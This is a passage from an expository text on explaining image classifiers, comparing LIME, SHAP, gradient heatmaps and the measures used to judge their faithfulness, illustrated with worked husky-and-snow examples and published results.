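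Lindl and colleagues found that LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of eight fixed-colour fill-ins, while LILI succeeded because LaMa can replace the shape as well as the colour. However, Quickshift often leaves a thin rim of an object outside its superpixel, and LaMa could use that rim to paint the object back in. In one photograph, it restored three rose hips that it was supposed to remove. LILI therefore lets the user expand each hidden area by a few pixels, and the rose hips disappeared with an expansion of 8 pixels.

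To check how realistic the altered copies were, the researchers compared 50,000 of them with 10,000 real photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in a network's internal features, so lower is better. LILI scored 6.7, LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. The older inpainting model in LIME-G therefore produced copies further from real photographs than LIME's flat patches did. A low distance does not prove that the removal worked, because an inpainting model that restored every hidden object perfectly would also score very well.

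The researchers also tested whether the classifier could still recognise the class from a tight crop around the highlighted regions. On 100 photographs, LILI with a 3-pixel expansion averaged −1.816 and LIME averaged −1.625, where lower is better. That difference equals a crop about 17% smaller at the same predicted probability, which is modest compared with the variation between photographs. The test rewards small crops, so it suits compact objects better than snow spread across the whole picture. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.4 for LIME.

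*Inpainting Insights* did not test LILI on a classifier known to rely on the background, and there is reason to expect it to work poorly on one. LaMa fills a gap to match its surroundings, so if one patch of snow is removed while others remain visible, it will probably fill the gap with more snow. LILI would then give the snow little weight, for much the same reason that LIME's default does. Replacing the entire background with grass, as in the background-swapping experiments, avoids this problem because no snow remains to influence the fill.

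### Stable explanations that are wrong

LIME did best on one of the study's measures. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times, with the same superpixels but new random copies, and compared how the runs ranked the ten most important superpixels. They used Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical:

W = 12 · D / (m² · (n³ − n))

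Here m is the number of runs and n is the number of superpixels, both 10 in this test. D is the sum of the squared differences between each superpixel's total rank over all the runs and the average of these totals. The mean W was 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G.

The researchers suggest that LIME is more stable because it always fills a hidden superpixel with the same colour, whereas an inpainting model's fill depends on which other regions are missing. Expanding the hidden areas also makes them overlap, so hiding one superpixel alters its neighbours.

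A fixed fill-in can also produce the same error in every LIME run. In the example with uniform snow, every run would give the snow a coefficient of about 0.034, and the rankings would agree almost perfectly. Using more copies would only bring the coefficients closer to the effect of replacing snow with flat white. A low W is a good reason to distrust a single heatmap, but a high W does not show that the fill-in removed the cue. LILI's slightly lower W does not show that it is less faithful, since some of the variation may come from fill-ins that remove more of the cue.

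### Cues without a location

Some cues, like the sepia tone of the "retro" photographs, extend across the whole image, so segmentation cannot isolate them. If the training photographs of wolves had been taken with an old camera, a classifier could learn to recognise wolves by a similar tint or a slight blur. LIME assigns coefficients only to regions, so no coefficient would represent a property of the whole image.

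The heatmap's appearance depends on how the classifier detects the tint. Suppose the tint adds 0.60 to the score when it covers the whole photograph, and proportionally less when it covers part of it. If the photograph has 60 superpixels of equal size, a fill-in that removes the tint would give each one a coefficient of 0.01. The heatmap would be evenly coloured, and a person could not tell whether the cue was the tint, the blur or something else that all the regions share. If instead a few tinted regions were enough for the full effect, hiding half of the picture would hardly change the score, and the coefficients would be close to zero.

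By default, LIME hides a region by filling it with the region's average colour. In a sepia image that colour is also sepia, so the tint remains. In a blurred image, the flat patch has even less fine detail than the region it replaces, so a classifier that treats blur as evidence of a wolf might give "wolf" a higher score when LIME hides the region. The region would then get a negative coefficient, as if it counted against "wolf".

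Smaller superpixels or a better inpainting model would not solve the problem, because the cue is spread across the whole photograph. A more direct test is to change the property everywhere in the image, for example by correcting the colours, and compare the scores before and after. But someone has to suspect the tint first, and an evenly coloured heatmap gives them little reason to suspect it.

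## Shapley values and gradient heatmaps

LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the altered copies, and with one weighting the same regression estimates Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here, the members are the regions of the photograph and the winnings are the classifier's score. Gradient methods instead use the network's internal calculations to find how the score responds to small changes in the pixels or in the features the network has detected.

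### Shapley values

Suppose every region of a photograph starts out hidden and the regions appear one at a time. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears. That change can depend on which regions are already visible, so a region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The three-region husky photograph has six orders:

| Order of appearance | Animal | Snow | Trees |
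|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, snow, trees | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Animal, trees, snow | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Snow, animal, trees | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Snow, trees, animal | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Trees, animal, snow | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Trees, snow, animal | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.675 | 0.05 |

As a formula, the Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (d − |C| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

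The sum runs over every set C of regions that does not include i. The total number of regions is d, |C| is the number of regions in C, and v(C) is the score when only the regions in C are visible. The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the regions in C come before i in a random order.

Each row of the table adds up to 0.85, the difference between the score for the full photograph (0.90) and the score with everything hidden (0.05). The averages therefore add up to this difference too, a property called *completeness*. Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), presents Shapley's proof that only this formula has completeness and three other properties. The other three are that interchangeable regions get equal values, a region that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two scores are the same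 weighted sum of the values for each score.

The three values match the equal-weight LIME coefficients only because the example has no interaction among more than two regions. For the classifier that needs five superpixels at once, equal-weight LIME gives each superpixel about 0.06, while the Shapley values are 0.2 each and add up to the full score of 1.

### How SHAP estimates the values

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of regions, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that the running time grows exponentially. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression can produce the same values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits a surrogate to the scores of masked copies, as LIME does, but a copy with k of its d regions visible has the weight

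π(k) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k) · k · (d − k) ]

where "d choose k" is the number of ways to pick k regions out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the surrogate has to match the scores of the fully hidden and fully visible photographs exactly. With three regions, the other six masks all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.125, 0.675 and 0.05.

For a photograph with 60 regions, this weighting gives about a third of the total finite weight to copies that hide ten regions or fewer, and another third to copies that show ten or fewer. By contrast, almost all of LIME's default copies hide about half the regions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice between the two kernels substantially changes how non-linear effects are divided among features. In its tests on two decision trees, regression estimated Shapley values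 much more accurately than averaging over a random sample of orders.

Kernel SHAP removes the choice of kernel width, but the user still chooses the regions, the fill-in and the number of copies. With a bad fill-in, Shapley values can satisfy completeness and still mislead. In the earlier example where a flat white patch replaces the snow, the Shapley values equal LIME's equal-weight coefficients. They add up exactly to the change in score, but the snow still ranks last.

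Some versions of SHAP replace a hidden feature with values that usually accompany the visible features, while others fill it in regardless of the visible features. Sarpong and Commey call the first kind conditional and the second interventional. The choice matters a great deal for spurious cues. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a score of 1 if there is snow and 0 otherwise. Half the photographs show wolves, always on snow, and half show huskies, never on snow. For a wolf on snow, the interventional version gives the snow 0.5 and the animal 0. In the conditional version, revealing the wolf alone raises the average score to 1, because every wolf in the data stands on snow. The animal and the snow then get 0.25 each, although the classifier ignores the animal.

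Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which version to use. One side recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one mixes association with causation. The other side objects that the interventional version tests a model on feature combinations that never occur. The interventional version is better for finding a spurious cue, because the conditional one tends to attribute some of the cue's effect to the animal.

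### Gradient methods

The plain input gradient is the slope of the class score f with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the method takes very little compute. But a slope can be small because the score has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the score rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. If x were the amount of snow, the gradient would make the snow look almost irrelevant to a classifier that depends on it.

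SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. This removes much of the speckle from a gradient heatmap, but if the classifier's output is nearly flat around the picture, the average gradient stays small when only a little noise is added. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the slope only from 0.034 to 0.038.

Integrated Gradients deals with the plateau by adding up slopes along a straight line from a baseline picture x′, often plain black, to the actual picture x:

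IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the picture. In the example, the result is 0.993, the whole rise in the score. Integrated Gradients is complete, like Shapley values, provided the score is smooth enough along the line. However, the integral is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero no matter how the classifier uses it. With a white baseline, for example, pure white snow gets no credit.

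Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass through ReLU units, which are common in image networks and output zero when their input is negative. An ordinary gradient passes back through a unit only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the gradient wherever it is negative. The resulting pictures are sharp, but their values are no longer slopes of the score. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which the pictures looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random values, so a sharp outline of a husky is poor evidence that the classifier uses the husky.

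Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional one. This layer consists of feature maps, each recording how strongly the network detects one learned pattern at each position of a coarse grid. The heatmap is

max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is the average slope of the class score with respect to that map. Software then enlarges the coarse result to the size of the photograph, which can blur the border between paws and snow. Averaging the slopes can also hide a cue. If a snow pattern raises the score at the bottom of the picture and lowers it equally at the top, its average slope is zero and the pattern disappears from the heatmap. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each position by its own slope.

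Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the output of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the score. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so one common rule adds a small constant to the denominator. In a ReLU network without bias terms, that rule reduces to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Other rules divide the relevance differently, so a description of an LRP heatmap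 is incomplete unless it names the rule.

### Why the methods disagree

These methods can give different numbers for the same photograph even with exact calculations. The table below compares five methods on the husky photograph, on two classifiers from the discussion of LIME, and on the function that levels off. For the two gradient methods, each region fades in from 0 (the fill-in) to 1 (its original content). The score is then the product of the five values when all five regions are necessary, and S₁ + S₂ − S₁S₂ when either of two snowy regions is enough.

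| Method | Snow in the husky photograph | One of five regions, all necessary | One of two regions, either enough | Score that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the region alone | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| Gradient | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.034 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.675 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Shapley value | 0.675 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.675 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.993 |

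All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Hiding one region measures the effect of removing it completely from an otherwise intact photograph, while the gradient measures the effect of a very slight change to that photograph. LIME and Shapley values average a region's effect over many partly covered photographs, with different weights, and Integrated Gradients averages over faded ones. Hiding one region and taking the gradient both start from the intact photograph, and both give zero to each of the two snowy regions, as does LIME with a very narrow kernel.

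The baseline can also change the attributions within a single method. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 from a baseline of (1, 0).

They conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share these choices. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing baselines and ways of removing features, and then measuring each method's sampling error. A disagreement should count as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

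The principle goes too far, however, because someone who knows what each method computes can learn about the classifier from differences between their results. If the gradient is near zero but removing the region has a large effect, the score has levelled off. If removing each region alone has no effect but their Shapley values are 0.5, the regions duplicate each other, which is useful to know when looking for a background cue.

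### A reporting checklist

Since so much depends on these choices, Sarpong and Commey propose that any study using such attributions should report ten things:

1. the model and the exact output it explains, such as a raw class score or a probability
2. what counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the heatmap
3. the baseline
4. how the method removes features
5. the path or sampling scheme
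6. which mathematical properties the method has
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. whether the heatmap changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failures that could apply

The checklist is a proposal by two researchers, not an agreed standard. Most published husky heatmaps would probably fail it on the second and fourth items alone. The checklist also has no separate item for what a reader intends to infer from the attribution, and a study could report all ten items and still draw a conclusion its numbers cannot support.

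### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine this kind of inference in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorems therefore apply to Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP, but not to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which do not have both properties.

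The user in the theorems wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. For a spurious cue, the user might ask whether the score responds at all to the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray. The user must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "flat" and "rising", from the attribution alone.

Three invented models show why this can be impossible. Each takes the brightness of one patch, which is 0.5 in the actual picture and 0 in the baseline:

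| Brightness | Flat model | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (the picture) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With a single feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. That difference is 0.5 for all three models, even though near the picture one model's score stays flat as brightness increases, one rises and one falls. The attribution can also change when the behaviour near the picture doesn't. If the flat model scored 0.6 at the baseline instead of 0.1, its attribution would drop to zero.

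The general proof follows the same pattern. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting what it does further from the input. They can therefore always find two models that share an attribution but differ in the respect the user cares about.

To state the result, they treat the user's decision as a statistical test. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the second. The theorem is

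specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No test based on the attribution alone can do better than a coin toss, which already reaches this limit with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black picture normally does. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine any candidate behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

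### How much the theorems rule out

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over all the models in the class, and training might rarely produce the models that give those worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this concern with a very simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the family.

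They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

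The image results are weak evidence about heatmaps of superpixels. Each feature was a single pixel, the researchers sampled ten pixels per test, and their version of LIME added noise to the pixels instead of hiding regions. The main task was also limited to predicting the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. Someone who asks whether a classifier relies on snow usually means a much larger change, such as replacing all the snow with grass.

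The theorems are still relevant to that question if the explanation used a different fill-in. The score with black patches does not determine the score with grass, no matter how SHAP divides up the difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorems assume features with a range of values, so they do not strictly cover criteria that a trial either applies or does not. Even so, a feature that is only present or absent can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output. Suppose trees raise the "wolf" score by 0.2 when the animal is visible and lower it by 0.2 when the animal is hidden. The trees' Shapley value is zero, but hiding the trees in the full photograph lowers the score by 0.2.

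Sarpong and Commey present the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, which is a broader claim than the one Bilodeau and colleagues prove. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) compares their result with its own impossibility result. Bilodeau and colleagues assume models that can behave in complicated ways, while *Sum-of-Parts* considers very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, which one linear attribution per feature cannot represent. It proposes attributing the prediction to groups of features instead. This suits the example of duplicated snow, where the two regions together have an effect that neither has alone, but only if the groups are chosen correctly. *Sum-of-Parts* has a network learn the groups during training, which does not directly help someone with an existing classifier.

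### Testing the behaviour directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating precisely what the user wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. For a single feature, suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of at least ε within a range δ. With n random values of the feature, a simple test never reports a response that is absent, and it detects a real one with probability of at least

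1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model are enough for a probability above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten watermark pixels, and at the same rate of growth 20 pixels would take about 200 million.

Someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on snow can avoid most of this computation by treating the whole background as one feature and replacing it with a few different scenes. Without a suspected cue, there are far too many combinations of pixels to try. In that case, an attribution can help people choose which region to alter first, and they can then test the classifier on the altered photographs to check whether that region matters.

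## Measures of faithfulness and why they disagree

Explanation methods often rank the features of the same input differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have proposed numerical measures of faithfulness to decide which explanation to believe, but the measures often disagree too.

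### LIME's recall test

The easiest case is a classifier whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016 on reviews of books and DVDs, 2,000 of each. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and restricted both so that they used at most ten words in any one review. They then explained the predictions for 400 test reviews from each set, listing up to ten words per explanation, and computed

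recall = (words the classifier used that the explanation lists) / (all words the classifier used)

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change a tree's prediction.

This result is weak evidence about deep networks. A ten-word explanation suits a classifier that uses ten words, and the log-odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum over words, close to the form that LIME fits. An image network may use thousands of pixels in combination, and nobody has a list of the right ones to compare with the explanation. Deleting words from a review also does not require choosing superpixels or what to fill them with. LIME used 15,000 altered copies of each review, while its software makes 1,000 of a photograph by default.

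Recall is also lenient. If the classifier used six words in a review, an explanation could list those six and four irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The signs and sizes of the coefficients do not affect the score.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Without a list of the right features, researchers can remove the ones that an explanation highlights and see what happens to the score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, define two measures of this kind. If R is the set of highlighted features and s is the score for the class that the classifier originally predicted, then

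comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the classifier needed the highlighted features, and low sufficiency, meaning that those features are enough to keep the score high.

The two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a photograph shows a husky wearing a collar, with one patch of snow on the left and one on the right. The "wolf" score is 0.05, plus 0.80 if at least one patch is visible, plus 0.05 if the collar is visible, so the full photograph scores 0.90.

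| Explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left patch | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Collar | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both patches | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

By comprehensiveness, the collar is a better explanation than the left patch of snow, even though the snow accounts for most of the score, because removing the left patch changes nothing while the right one is still there. By sufficiency, the left patch is far better than the collar.

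An explanation that includes both patches does well on both measures, so the conflict comes partly from comparing explanations limited to one region. But sufficiency does not distinguish the complete explanation from the incomplete one, since both score 0.05. This is a good reason to report both measures when a cue covers much of the background.

Reversals also occur with real classifiers. DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the words in a text: LIME, gradients, and attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of the text. They computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had slightly better sufficiency on five of them, by at most 0.015.

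LIME had the best result on six of the seven datasets by either measure. This is less impressive than it looks because LIME, like the measures, works by deleting words. On the movie reviews, attention agreed best with the words people had marked as evidence, yet its comprehensiveness was 0.129, compared with 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for words chosen at random. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim their measures are the best available, and they call measuring faithfulness an open question.

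### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only a list of features. One way to test the numbers in an attribution is to treat them as predictions. If the left patch has an attribution of 0.40, then removing it should lower the score by 0.40. Yeh and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called *infidelity* in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019):

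infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over many such changes. When the change I removes whole regions, φ·I is the sum of their attributions, so infidelity is the average squared error of the predicted drop in score, and lower values are better.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes *faithfulness correlation*, a less demanding measure related to infidelity. It removes random sets of regions, all of the same size, and correlates the total attribution of each set with the drop in score. Doubling every attribution would change the infidelity but not the correlation.

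Both measures depend heavily on which changes the researcher tries. In the photograph with the collar, the Shapley values are 0.40 for each of the two patches of snow and 0.05 for the collar. Hiding each region alone gives attributions of 0 for each patch and 0.05 for the collar.

| Measure | Changes tried | Shapley values | Hiding each region alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | One region removed | 0.107 | 0 |
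| Infidelity | Every combination, equally often | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | One region removed | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation | Two regions removed | +1 | −1 |

The Shapley values look wrong if the test removes one region at a time, because they predict a drop of 0.40 for each patch and the score does not change. If the test also removes several regions together, the other attribution looks worse, because it predicts no drop when both patches are removed and the score falls by 0.80. The correlations are this extreme only because there are three regions, and two of the three possible sets always give the same result. A photograph with 60 regions would give less extreme correlations, but the ranking could still change with the number of regions removed together.

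Yeh and colleagues also show that many existing explanation methods achieve the lowest possible infidelity under particular kinds of changes to the input. Someone who chooses the changes can therefore determine which method scores best, perhaps without noticing.

### Deletion curves

A deletion curve avoids fixing the number of highlighted features in advance. The test removes regions one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and averages the drop in score over the steps:

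AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ [ s(x) − s(x without the top k regions) ]

The sum runs from k = 0 to k = L. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve". According to Shanklin and colleagues, Samek and colleagues used the measure in 2017, replacing squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours.

For the husky with the collar, deleting the left patch, then the right patch, then the collar gives drops of 0, 0, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.41. Deleting the collar first, then the left and right patches, gives drops of 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, which average 0.24. The deletion curve therefore ranks the snow above the collar, whereas comprehensiveness with a single region ranked the collar above the snow. But an explanation that ranks the left patch first, the collar second and the right patch last averages only 0.225, slightly less than the one that starts with the collar. Ranking a snow patch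 first adds almost nothing to its average, because deleting snow lowers the score only once both patches are gone.

An insertion curve works in the other direction, starting from a blurred copy of the picture and restoring the regions in order of importance. A better explanation brings the score back sooner. When there is snow in two places, restoring one patch brings back most of the score, so insertion gives the snow credit at the first step.

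Another measure for text is the share of words one must remove, most important first, before the predicted class changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explanations that score best on this measure can score worst on sufficiency, and calls the consistency between faithfulness measures questionable.

### Retraining without the top features

When a classifier's accuracy falls on altered pictures, the cause may be the lost information or simply the unfamiliar look of the pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

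1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each attribution method ranked as most important, from 10% to 90% of each image, in ImageNet and in collections of bird and food photographs. They then trained five ResNet-50 networks on the altered images for every combination of method and removal level. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution is supposed to be.

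Their results with random pixels show why retraining matters. An ordinary network reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, but the original network could not use it.

Three attribution methods, Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, did worse than a random ranking. Removing the pixels they ranked as most important lowered the retrained network's accuracy less than removing pixels at random. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using any network. SmoothGrad did not help. The variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

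ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained network is a different classifier from the one being explained. Suppose two patches of snow predict the label equally well, but the original classifier uses only the left one. A faithful attribution ranks the left patch first. When that patch is removed, the new network learns to use the right one, accuracy does not fall, and the faithful attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information can delay the fall in accuracy, and they test several removal levels partly for that reason. Testing several levels helps only if the attribution ranks the right patch soon after the left. A faithful attribution need not do so, because the original classifier ignores the right patch. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than the features a particular model uses.

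Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that because of this weakness, the test can reward an explanation that carries no information about the model. In their example, an input has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. If a heatmap marks the second pixel, it scores badly even when it describes the model's behaviour correctly, because the label can still be read from the first pixel after the second is removed. A heatmap that always marks the first pixel, whatever the model, gets the best possible score.

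They then looked for the same effect in real images by blurring heatmaps. A blur uses only the heatmap, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the classifier. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal levels. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently. The direction is very consistent, although some of the differences were small and the 81 comparisons are not independent tests, because they share the same few datasets.

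The likely reason is that a blurred heatmap removes solid areas, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that give away what is missing. Song and colleagues removed parts of bird photographs without using any attribution, either as scattered pixels or as one random rectangle:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
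| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Two years earlier, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a sign of the same bias when smoothing its heatmaps improved their ROAR result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The bias may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. It does not explain as easily why gradients did worse than randomly chosen pixels, which are also scattered.

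### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the network but keeps the image the same. According to Hooker and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a model's weights or its training labels with random ones and measured how much the attributions changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about wolves, so if its heatmap looks the same as the trained network's, the heatmap cannot be showing what the network learned in training.

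The Sobel filter fails most clearly. It may trace the outline of a husky neatly, but its output is identical for every network. Guided Backpropagation comes close, since its pictures looked much the same after randomisation.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A program could compute an arbitrary number from the weights and highlight the region with that number. Its heatmaps would change completely with every new set of weights but explain nothing. LIME with a fill-in that leaves the snow in place would probably also pass, because a random network gives different scores, but it would still miss the snow.

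A failure can also be misleading. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always assigns zero to black pixels, so any two of its heatmaps for the same photograph match at those pixels even if they differ elsewhere. A measure of overall similarity would count that match as resemblance. The check is therefore best for ruling out methods that hardly depend on the network, and it cannot rank methods that do depend on it.

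### The dispute over what faithfulness requires

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. Using an invented classifier with four features and a maximum score of 20, they prove that three of the measures can each rank a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the result does not depend on an odd interaction in which more evidence lowers it. They compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and the other two measures using the two features with the highest attributions.

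| Attributions of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

These values are exact, so better measurement would not bring the measures together. To show where they part, Shanklin and colleagues write them in a common form:

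Faith = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

ν determines which comparisons count, such as removing the top region or removing random sets. ℓ judges the classifier's response to each comparison ω, and so fixes what the explanation is taken to claim. A combines the judgments, usually by averaging them. Comprehensiveness takes "left patch" to claim that the score depends on the left patch, which is false in the example with the collar. Sufficiency takes the same words to claim that the left patch is nearly enough to produce the score, which is true. Infidelity takes an attribution to predict the size of each change, and faithfulness correlation takes it to predict only that larger totals go with larger drops.

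Shanklin and colleagues fit eight measures into this form, but not ROAR, because the form requires the classifier to stay fixed. They conclude that requiring an explanation to be accurate about the model does not determine which claim the explanation makes. Anyone who uses a measure has to justify the choices built into it by the purpose of the explanation.

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select them. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower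 the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues do not propose ranking the factors by their individual effects instead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one alone changes nothing, so neither gets credit, as with the two patches of snow. They give good reasons to compare the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold. Their framework also shows that one must choose how to treat joint effects, but they leave that choice open in their own example, where it is the hardest part.

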